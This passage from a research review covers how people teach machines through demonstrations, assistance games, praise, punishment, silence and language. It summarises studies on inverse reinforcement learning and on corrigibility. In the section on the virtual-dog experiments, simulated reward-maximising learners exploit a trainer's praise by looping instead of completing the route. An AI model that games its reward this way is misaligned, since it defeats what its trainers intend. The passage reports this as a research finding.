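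Adults thus gained more from a teacher's effort to teach than from knowing about that effort, which fits the imbalance in the word games and the rectangle game.

Knowing that a demonstration was meant to teach mattered more in some studies of children that *Communication in Action* reanalyses. In a 2013 experiment by Király and colleagues, infants watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with the head, with hands either free on the table or busy holding a blanket. When the adult had first called the infant by name and got their attention, infants copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands had been free. Without this engagement, there was no detectable difference. Using the head looks like part of the lesson when the adult could have used their hands instead, but not when their hands were full.

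In a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman, a block landed on some paperclips while an adult was tidying up, and the paperclips stuck to it. Four-year-olds then played with similar blocks that were not magnetic. They tried longer to pick up paperclips if the adult had said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had placed the block there silently or had apparently dropped it. Three-year-olds did not show this difference. The result is compatible with the finding that preschoolers explored a toy less after a lesson, because both groups treated what the adult had shown them as the thing worth knowing.

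Ho and colleagues built models of a pragmatic observer that reproduce these results in a range of settings. But they built the models after the results were known, and they had to decide what the child in each study could have believed beforehand, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

### Two artificial agents

In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) tested whether machines benefit from teaching and learning in this way, using two simulated robot arms and three coloured blocks. The 35 goals were defined by which blocks were close together and which were stacked. Suppose the red and green blocks are together, the blue one is some way off, and the goal is to have blue next to green. Moving the blue block over would also put it near the red one, so an observer could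 not tell which was intended. Moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear, because the red block is left behind.

Their naive teacher (a literal teacher, in our earlier terms) learned by trial and error to reach every goal. The pedagogic teacher received an extra reward during training whenever it could work out its own goal from its movements with Bayes' rule. The researchers then picked 500 situations in which one outcome could satisfy two goals. The naive teacher's demonstrations of the two goals ended with the same result in 64% of cases, and the pedagogic teacher's in 9%.

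The learner was not told the goal of a demonstration. It used Bayes' rule to guess the goal, based on how likely it would have been to make the same movements itself under each goal, and the teacher told it whether the guess was right. It kept only the demonstrations whose goals it had guessed correctly, and it also practised on its own. Like the pedagogic teacher, the "pragmatic" learner received an extra reward when its own movements revealed its goal. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the learner correctly inferred the goal of a new demonstration, and the second is how often it could reach a goal.

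| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 per goal | 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9% / 50.2% | 68.9% / 90.6% | 75.3% / 93.3% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3% / 84.8% | 76.3% / 95.5% | 76.0% / 96.6% |
| Pedagogic, literal | 49.6% / 62.7% | 78.8% / 91.5% | 80.0% / 94.5% |
| Pedagogic, pragmatic | 69.2% / 89.4% | 82.2% / 96.8% | 84.7% / 97.1% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, replacing a literal learner with a pragmatic one helped more than replacing a naive teacher with a pedagogic one, and doing both helped most. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, a pragmatic learner was hardly better than a literal one at understanding a naive teacher. The pedagogic teacher still gave an advantage of about 5 percentage points with a literal learner and nearly 9 with a pragmatic one.

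This learner is "pragmatic" in a different sense from Grice's. It has learned to move differently for different goals, and it interprets the teacher's demonstrations by comparing them with what it would have done itself, which makes its guesses better. It does not reason that the teacher chose one demonstration over another for its benefit. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither agent has a model of the other, so their results don't test the inference Grice described, though they are good evidence that clear demonstrations help a machine.

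The experiments also used far more demonstrations than a human teacher could offer. The smallest condition in the table used 3,500, or 100 for each of the 35 goals, and no pair of agents mastered every goal with fewer than 100 per goal. Both agents had the same kind of body and the same list of goals.

### Recent work with robots

Some researchers would rather have the teacher state what matters than have the robot infer it. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a system that has people use physical markers and spoken or written language while they demonstrate a task, so that the robot learns the reasons for their actions. A camera image contains many details irrelevant to the task, and the movements alone may not show which details the person was responding to.

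*Show or Tell?* used a cooperative teaching game to compare language with demonstration when the teacher and learner perceived different things. The mismatch harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances. This is a reason to use both when teaching robots, because their sensors rarely pick up exactly what a person sees.

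A robot may also have to recognise when a person is demonstrating. For *Teaching is a Process* (2026), people described how they would teach a robot, and their answers included five kinds of signal. Demonstrating was one, and others included praising or penalising the robot, correcting its attempts and deliberately leaving it alone. A robot that treated every intervention as a demonstration would misunderstand much of that teaching.

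In all the experiments with people described so far, the learner watched first and acted later. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) applies the same layers of reasoning to a robot that responds while the person is still working. In this setting, an action that informs the robot can be worth the effort immediately, because it makes the robot's next move more likely to help.

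## Working towards a goal only the human knows

A robot that helps a person while she works has to pursue a goal that only she knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described this situation as a cooperative game with two players. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game.

### A shared reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they like coffee, but if it adopts their reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes people do the task efficiently. Someone who makes coffee efficiently won't stop to show where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

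In an assistance game, the human and the robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ is what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Each sees what the other does. The best solution is the pair of policies, or rules for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

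The reward function has no term for teaching. The human teaches only when the reward gained from a better-informed robot will exceed the reward lost by teaching, and the robot likewise learns from her to increase the reward. In Shafto and colleagues' model, by contrast, the teacher's only aim was to give the learner the right belief.

### Why acting as if alone can be a mistake

Suppose a paperclip is worth θ points to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

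If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she acted as though she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 points. A robot that expects this would conclude that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 points. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1 point, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. She loses 0.02 points on the items she makes but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

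Making one of each leads to 51 points in total whatever her taste, whereas making two paperclips leads to 92θ. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, about 0.45 to 0.55. Someone acting as if alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that acting as if alone is sometimes suboptimal, even when the robot expects the person to act that way.

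They also ran a simulation in which a program played the human. It steered a robot around a grid while the robot inferred which places were valuable, and then the robot carried on alone from a random position. In their illustrated example, an expert demonstration went straight to the best place and stayed there, while an instructive one visited both good places. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones, even though it used a standard literal algorithm.

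The instructive demonstrations worked best when the robot expected the human to make a moderate number of mistakes. A robot that expects random behaviour can't learn anything from her path, and one that expects perfection can't tell which of the many reward functions with the same best path is hers.

### When each choice depends on the other

Finding the best pair of policies is difficult because two players are planning at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with a single planner who can't see θ. The robot then needs to track only the state and its own belief about θ. But their solution requires a human who never makes mistakes and can agree on a plan with the robot before she learns her goal.

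Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced her with someone who makes noisily rational choices. The robot moves first in each turn, and the human sees its move before she chooses hers. Let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect from these actions if the robot's current belief is b. Her choice follows the usual formula:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

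The robot treats this probability as the likelihood in Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) × b(θ)

It chooses the action with the highest expected Q under its current belief. The last equation defines Q as the immediate reward plus what the pair can expect afterwards:

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ × E[Q(s′, b′, a_H′, a_R′; θ)]

The primes mark the next turn, E is an average over what may happen, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

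The equations are circular because the human's action depends on Q, Q depends on what the robot will believe afterwards, and that belief depends on how likely she was to take that action under each goal. Fisac and colleagues solve the equations backwards from the final turn, finding at each turn a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other. They call the result a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. They assume that the human knows the robot's belief or can work it out from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her errors about this as part of the noise.

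In one of their examples, a human and a robot make a meal together. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toast. Only the robot can purée and toast. The human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. When she waits on her second turn, a literal robot, which assumes she is acting as if it already knew her goal, still believes that she wants salad. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, and helps her make soup. She acts the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot interprets her actions.

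With four recipes and a robot that starts out undecided, the simulated pairs cooked the right meal this often:

| How reliably the human chooses | Human acts as if alone, literal robot | Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the human is so erratic that neither robot can learn much from her. At β = 2.5, the equilibrium does about as well as the literal method with a human who makes no mistakes. But the simulated human followed the robot's model of her exactly, which no real cook would do. The human's behaviour and the robot's both differ between the two columns, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

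### A faster calculation, and where the gain comes from

The planner in the 2016 reduction has to choose a rule for the human that specifies her action under every possible goal. With four actions and four goals, there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules. The robot also has four actions, so the planner has 1,024 options at every step.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the planner can skip most of them. (A Bellman update calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it.) Because the human knows her goal, the planner can directly work out her best action under each goal for any given robot plan. It then has to compare only the robot's four actions. Malik and colleagues proved that this shortcut still finds the best solution. It also works for a noisily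 rational human, or any other human whose choices depend only on the values of her actions.

The new method cut the time needed to solve a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved a six-recipe version in 0.3 seconds. Larger games still needed approximate methods.

Malik and colleagues could now examine the solutions to bigger games. In one, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot begins by preparing meat, which both recipes need. She then adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Adding bread could confuse the robot, because soup needs bread too. Waiting uses up a turn, but it shows the robot that she doesn't want soup.

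They also varied the human and the robot separately in a task with three ingredients and four recipes. "Pedagogic" below describes a simulated human who takes the robot's belief into account when planning.

| Simulated human | Pragmatic robot expecting no mistakes | Pragmatic robot expecting noise | Literal robot expecting no mistakes | Literal robot expecting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
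| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| As if alone, no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| As if alone, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

In this task, the human's behaviour mattered much more than the robot's interpretation. When the human was pedagogic, a literal robot that expected no mistakes did as well as either pragmatic robot. This agrees with Ho and colleagues' results for the tile demonstrations.

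The soup example seems to contradict this, because the outcome there depended entirely on interpretation. A likely explanation is that the robot in that example began with the wrong belief, whereas the robots in the table began undecided. A slight hint may be enough for an undecided robot to choose correctly, but a robot that already favours the wrong goal needs stronger evidence, which a literal reading may not provide.

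### More than one workable convention

An equilibrium requires only that the human's signals and the robot's interpretations match. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. If she expects the robot to fetch the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue when she wants red, and the robot should keep interpreting it that way. This pair of policies works as well as the more obvious one, and the equations give no basis for choosing between them.

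In the number game, starting from a literal teacher settled which convention to use, but the buttons offer no such starting point. If pressing them achieves nothing by itself, someone who ignored the robot would be equally likely to press either, so a literal robot would learn nothing and further reasoning would not help. People would probably match the colours anyway. Fisac and colleagues compare this to what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, solutions that people settle on because they stand out. A robot would need to know something about what stands out to people.

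Conventions can also be far from obvious. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and rely on a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, calculated how often plays would fail if hints meant only what they literally say. Plays by people on an online platform failed 26 percentage points less often than that. The gap was about 2 points for an artificial agent trained to take hints literally, and rose to 22 among agents trained to read more into them.

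People's biggest advantage over the agents came from hints about one card that really referred to another. For cards played straight after a colour hint about a different card, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for the most advanced agents. The platform's community publishes and teaches its conventions, so the human figure is for trained players. The results still suggest that two agents can develop effective conventions without learning one that human partners rely on. Fukushima and Puphal did not pair people with the agents to test this.

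### A belief the human cannot change

How stubborn can a literal robot with the wrong belief be? Lazarski and Fisac (2026) worked this out for a block-building game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. The human and the robot have already stacked one block on another, and each has one more to add, starting with the human. Goal A needs both new blocks at the side of the stack. Goal B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1, which gives these totals:

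| Human's block, then robot's | Reward if the goal is A | Reward if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

If the human wants A, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants B, either position is correct, and someone who ignored the robot would choose each half the time. A literal robot that sees a side block therefore uses a likelihood of 1 for A and 1/2 for B. If its prior belief in A was b, its new belief is

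b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 1/2, this gives 2/3, the same value that seeing a 4 gave for "multiples of four" under strong sampling. With b = 0.2, it gives only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. The human can't prevent this by putting her own block on top, because that spoils A.

The same thing happens whenever b is below 1/3, since the robot's belief in A then stays below one half. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. The human can't get past it by choosing more carefully, because the formula already assumes that she makes no mistakes. In general, a ceiling appears whenever the best action for one goal is also among the best for another.

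### One more round of reasoning

To remove the ceiling, Lazarski and Fisac use four levels of reasoning:

- H0 is a human who acts as if alone.
- R1 is a literal robot that expects H0. It usually picks the better response according to its belief, but sometimes picks the other.
- H2 is a human who plans for R1.
- R3 is a pragmatic robot that expects H2.

When b is again 0.2 and R1 chooses with β = 1, a side block leads R1 to give A a probability of 1/3 and to add a side block of its own 34% of the time. After a top block, R1 gives B a probability of 1 and correctly adds a side block 88% of the time.

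If H2 wants B, she can therefore expect 1.76 points from putting her block on top and 1.32 from putting it at the side. The top is better because it leaves R1 in no doubt about her goal. If she wants A, she can expect 0.68 points from the side and −0.24 from the top. So she puts her block at the side for A and on top for B, and R3 concludes that a side block means A, however unlikely A seemed beforehand. The argument resembles the one about "blue" in the three-object game.

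This argument depends on R1's occasional errors. Without them, R1 would always answer a side block with a top one and a top block with a side one. H2 would then earn 2 points for B and nothing for A wherever she put her block, so she would have no reason to prefer either position. As R1's errors become rarer, her preference weakens, and R3 must expect her to act on it more consistently. With b = 0.2 and β = 1 for R1, R3 favours A after a side block only if the human's β is above about 2.7. If R1's β is 10, the human's must be above 500. No real person is that consistent about such a small advantage, so R3 should not model R1 as nearly error-free.

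Lazarski and Fisac prove that one such round is enough for the pair to reach the best possible solution under two conditions. First, each goal must have its own signals, so that none of H2's best actions for one goal is also a best action for another. Second, the pair must still be able to get as much reward while signalling as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The proof also takes both players' β to infinity, so the result describes the limit of perfect rationality.

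When the conditions hold, the human's first move reveals her goal to the robot, and the two then earn the highest reward any pair could. Since they share the reward, neither can gain by doing something else, and further levels of reasoning would add nothing. Checking the conditions and finding the signals takes a number of steps proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has, so a robot could do it during the task.

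The block game meets both conditions, but many tasks would not. The first condition requires at least as many distinguishable actions as goals, and the paperclip game has only three human actions for infinitely many values of θ. That game also fails the second, since a human with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 points to send her signal.

Lazarski and Fisac call R3 corrigible, meaning that the human can always redirect it through her actions, whatever it believed at first. The literal robot is incorrigible in this sense when b is below 1/3. AI safety researchers often use the word differently, for a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines when an AI system has an incentive to defer to a human in that way. R3 would respond to a side block even if the human had put it there without thinking. A related objection is that literal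 robots are safer. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome. Their results come entirely from calculation, not from people playing the game.

### Assistants working with people

Malik and colleagues tried their cooking task on people in a pilot study that they call very preliminary. Twelve participants worked with two virtual robots. The researchers introduced the pragmatic one as a "student" that expected to be taught, and the literal one as an "observer" that would learn by watching. Participants used each robot four times, with two to five possible recipes, and the person and robot had only two turns to make the right one.

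Across all the tasks, people succeeded only marginally more often with the pragmatic robot (p = 0.08). The pragmatic robot was clearly better with five recipes but no better with fewer. Each person did the five-recipe task once with each robot, so that result rests on 12 attempts per robot. Ten of the 12 people preferred the pragmatic robot, though its description as a student may have influenced them. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots. One had picked ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible", as the model predicts a pedagogic human would.

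Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for a far larger game, a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. The assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the player's plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. It uses a neural network to predict the plan and the player's next actions, then searches ahead for its own best move.

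Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human player and then trained this assistant to respond to it as well as possible, so the assistant does not reach an equilibrium in Fisac and colleagues' sense. A human model that approximated noisily rational choice predicted real players' actions poorly, and it completed 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real players. The researchers instead combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions. An experienced player helped in half of those sessions, so the recordings may include some signals meant for a helper.

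In the main study, each participant built the same house several times, including once alone and once with each of three helpers. With the new assistant, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate one. The study didn't include an assistant that expected to be taught, so it can't show whether people would have benefited more from that kind of assistant.

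Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others.

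## Praise, punishment and silence

The Minecraft player who broke a surplus block was still helping to build the house. A trainer may instead leave the whole task to the learner and only judge its attempts, as people do when they train dogs. She can praise or scold, give a treat or withhold one, or do nothing.

A learner can treat praise as a reward and try to collect as much as possible, or treat it as a message that its last action was right. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, point out that psychologists have often assumed the first. Both approaches lead to the same behaviour if the learner has only one choice to make, such as which lever to press, but they can lead to very different behaviour in a task with several steps.

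### How praise for progress can go wrong

Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they give feedback in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a house in the top right corner. The correct route follows a path up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares are garden.

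Suppose the owner gives the dog a point for every right step, including any step out of the garden, and takes one away for every wrong step. The right route home earns 4 points and ends the lesson. But the dog could go up, up and right, then down twice through the garden and left to where it started. Four of those steps earn a point and two lose one, so each lap is worth 2 points. A dog that wants points and has ten steps should do one lap and then go home, for a total of 6 points, while one with no limit on its steps should keep doing laps and never go home.

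Such a learner picks the action with the highest Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect from then on, with the trainer's feedback counted as reward. A learner that treats feedback as messages uses Bayes' rule to infer which action is right in each state. It gains nothing from the lap, because it uses the points only as evidence of which steps are right.

The owner could keep the lap from earning a net reward by giving less for steps along the way or by punishing wrong steps more heavily. In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 dogs take one step each, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also said which combinations of feedback a dog would like overall, such as two scoldings and three words of praise. Judging by those answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would enjoy repeating. On average, the six-step lap was worth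 1.2 points, on a scale where one step could earn at most 1.

The feedback of 15 people fitted well with the idea that they were sending messages about right actions, but another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. Such praise also creates loops, since the dog can earn it repeatedly by walking back and forth along the path.

These people saw each dog only once, and might have praised a dog less if they had watched it improve. In two further experiments, people trained a single dog that the researchers had programmed to improve regardless of the feedback it received. After two days of perfect behaviour, the lap was still worth 0.67 points on average. After seven perfect days it was worth 0.19, which was not reliably more than zero. People gradually reduced their praise for the right steps but did not stop giving it.

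In the last set of experiments, the learners actually responded to feedback. There were three versions with 180 people each, two with dogs and one with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Each person trained one of six programs, four that maximised reward and two that treated feedback as messages. All six generally learned to stay on the path, but people were much more successful at teaching the whole route to the two that treated feedback as messages. The reward-maximising programs tended to exploit the praise for steps along the way.

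The reward maximisers could learn the task. A simulated trainer taught all six programs by giving a large reward for reaching the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden. People did not switch to this approach when their learner went in loops. In one version, they even gave more praise to programs that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error, although the planners were better at exploiting it.

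This is good evidence that people mean their feedback as a message, at least when they train a character on a screen. It doesn't show that real dogs would walk in circles, because the simulated learners had no wishes, while a tired or hungry dog might go home anyway. People who receive feedback also seem to expect it to carry a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expected a harmless punishment that communicated something to work as well as a harmful one.

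### What a trainer's silence means

If feedback is a message, its absence may be one too. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and ignore the rest, so a dog that gets no treat from them has probably done something wrong. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues built this inference into two learning algorithms in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). Loftin, Peng and colleagues gave a fuller account, with more experiments, in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015).

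In their model, the trainer first judges whether an action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If she thinks it was right, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes it. This gives the probability of each response:

| Her response | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
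|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

Suppose a trainer never misjudges an action, and stays silent after 10% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones. If the learner thought an action equally likely to be right or wrong, the trainer's silence raises the probability that it was wrong to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. Another trainer mostly punishes, and stays silent after 90% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones. Her silence makes it 90% likely that the action was right.

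Mistakes weaken the inference from silence only a little. If the first trainer misjudges 5% of actions, her silence still makes it 86% likely that the action was wrong, which is odds of about 6 to 1. An explicit punishment gives odds of 19 to 1, so two silences together are stronger evidence than one punishment. The odds for praise and punishment depend only on ε, because the term for how often she gives them is the same in both columns and cancels out. A learner therefore needs to know the trainer's habits to interpret silence, but not to interpret praise or punishment.

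Silence provides no evidence about whether an action was right if it is equally likely after right and wrong actions. A trainer who has left the room is silent in both cases, just as a person offered only tea will take tea whether or not they prefer coffee. Silence from people who seldom respond provides little evidence. Suppose an app's users leave 97% of good answers and 95% of bad ones unrated (invented figures). A missing rating then raises the probability that an answer was good from 50% to only 50.5%.

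### Learning the trainer's habits

Loftin and colleagues tested their algorithms in a game where a dog guards a field against rats. The rats come from twelve places, and each time the dog runs up, down, left or right. For each place, the first algorithm, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), starts by giving all four directions a probability of 25%. It tries the most probable direction, then applies Bayes' rule with the likelihoods in the table above. If the dog runs left and the first trainer, again assumed to make no mistakes, stays silent, the probability of "left" falls to about 4% and each of the others rises to 32%.

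SABL needs to know μ₊ and μ₋ in advance. The second algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), works them out during training. For example, praise may already have shown that the dog should run up when a rat comes from the top. If the trainer was silent whenever it ran another way, her silence probably means "wrong", and the algorithm can apply that to rats from other places. It guesses the right behaviour, uses the guess to estimate the trainer's habits, uses those habits to improve the guess, and repeats this until nothing changes. For each place, it then picks the direction with the highest score:

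score = A × (praises − punishments) + B × silences

The weight A is positive if the trainer is right more often than not. B is positive if her silences seem to follow right actions and negative if they seem to follow wrong ones.

People's habits did vary. Loftin and colleagues classified each training session by whether the person responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones:

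| Training sessions by | Responded to both | Mostly praised | Mostly punished | Mostly silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, many with experience of training dogs | 93 | 125 | 6 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 446 | 59 | 4 | 10 |

The second row combines three studies in which the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. Its appearance did not significantly affect people's habits. Experience seems to have mattered more, because in the first volunteer study people who had trained dogs were more likely to give mostly praise. Silence was informative in over half of the volunteers' sessions, but in far fewer of the Mechanical Turk workers' sessions.

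In that first volunteer study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions. Two algorithms that treated feedback as numbers and picked the action with the best average did so in 17% and 19%. The study didn't test whether learning from silence helps, because the researchers had set μ₊ equal to μ₋, which makes SABL ignore silence. The gain must have come from how SABL handled praise and punishment. For instance, it allowed for mistakes and counted only the trainer's last response to each action.

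The second volunteer study did test the use of silence, by comparing SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two reached 75% accuracy about equally fast, as expected if I-SABL first needs some explicit feedback to learn the trainer's habits. But only 26 people completed any training, and nearly everyone in the study had trained dogs. The participants gave mostly praise, and I-SABL should help most with trainers who mostly praise.

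Simulated trainers show what happens when the learner is wrong about the trainer's habits. In a larger grid with 192 possible tasks, Loftin and colleagues measured how many steps it took on average to identify the right one:

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL expecting both | SABL expecting mostly praise | SABL expecting mostly punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
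| Mostly praises | 69 | 153 | 65 | usually failed |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the time needed to learn from a trainer who mostly gave one kind of feedback, and misinterpreting it usually prevented learning altogether. I-SABL always did nearly as well as the version that knew the trainer's habits from the start. With the trainer who mostly punished, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit responses, because as it improved, her silences increasingly confirmed that it was right.

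### Feedback that depends on the learner's progress

SABL and I-SABL assume that the trainer judges each action against the behaviour she ultimately wants. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people also consider the learner's earlier behaviour. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, "bad" dogs walked straight through the green squares, "alright" dogs took a safe detour, and "good" dogs took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

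People then rated the first step of that round on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was 9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for dogs that had been alright and −10.8 for dogs that had been good. People tended to praise the same step when it was an improvement and criticize it otherwise. The difference between the last two averages was not significant, and MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

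Praise can thus reveal what the trainer expected. Ho and colleagues describe experiments by Meyer and others in which people who believed the teacher knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. A teacher who knows what a pupil can do and still praises him for an easy sum presumably didn't expect much of him.

MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

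A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is now the value of an action by the trainer's standards, and V(s) is the average value of what the learner currently does in that state. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the learner always takes the worst, the middle one has an advantage of +5 and deserves praise. Once the learner always takes the best, the same middle action has an advantage of −5 and deserves criticism. The best action then has an advantage of zero, so a trainer who follows this rule falls silent once the learner has mastered the task.

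Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), uses the trainer's response f directly as an estimate of the advantage:

change in θ = α × f × ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the learner's current probability of taking action a in state s, θ are the parameters that determine it, and α is the step size. Praise moves the parameters along the gradient ∇, which makes the action more likely. Punishment moves them in the opposite direction, and silence leaves them unchanged.

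One of the researchers used COACH to train a wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. An earlier method, TAMER, learned only three of them. TAMER learns to predict the number a trainer will give for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction, so weak praise can make an action less likely. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball with many rapid rewards, then gave it one more reward for staying. This lowered TAMER's prediction for staying, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any praise makes an action more likely. But the trainer knew how COACH worked, so the demonstration doesn't show how well it would work for ordinary users.

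*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can settle on suboptimal behaviour even when the feedback matches the advantage function. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for this and two other kinds of feedback.

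COACH learns nothing from silence, but it also isn't harmed when a trainer praises less as the learner improves. The same trainer could mislead I-SABL. If her early silences followed mistakes, I-SABL may treat her later silences as criticism, although they mostly follow correct actions. One of Loftin and colleagues' participants described training this way, rewarding every correct response at first, then only some, and ignoring mistakes throughout. Such changes may be uncommon in a short lesson, since people kept to one strategy in 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study.

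## Instructions and descriptions in ordinary language

A trainer who can praise a learner can usually talk to it as well. Suppose a cleaning robot has gone to recharge in the kitchen, and its owner would rather it used the living room. "Not a good move" is an evaluation of what the robot did. "You should have gone to the living room" is an instruction, which names an action. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is a description, which tells the robot how she values some feature of the world.

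Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built learners that could use all three. They first had 104 pairs of people play a game, to see what people say when their language is unrestricted. One player, the learner, steered a robot and had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes from one of four corners. The other, the teacher, could see how many points each object was worth, from −10 to 10, while the learner saw only colours and shapes. An object's colour determined whether it added or subtracted points, and its shape determined how many. After each of ten rounds, the teacher could type anything she liked.

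Evaluations appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in only 6%. Instructions were probably rare because it is easier to say which objects are valuable than to explain the best route. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move on to praise as the learner improved.

### From a remark to a reward

The literal learner in this study turns each remark into an equation:

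sentiment = f₁ × w₁ + f₂ × w₂ + … + noise

Each w is the unknown value of one kind of object, and each f is the share of the remark that concerns it. A standard program rates how positive or negative the wording is, from −30 to 30. The shares come from the objects the learner has just collected if the remark is an evaluation, from the objects in the corner the teacher named if it is an instruction, and from the kinds of object she mentioned if it is a description.

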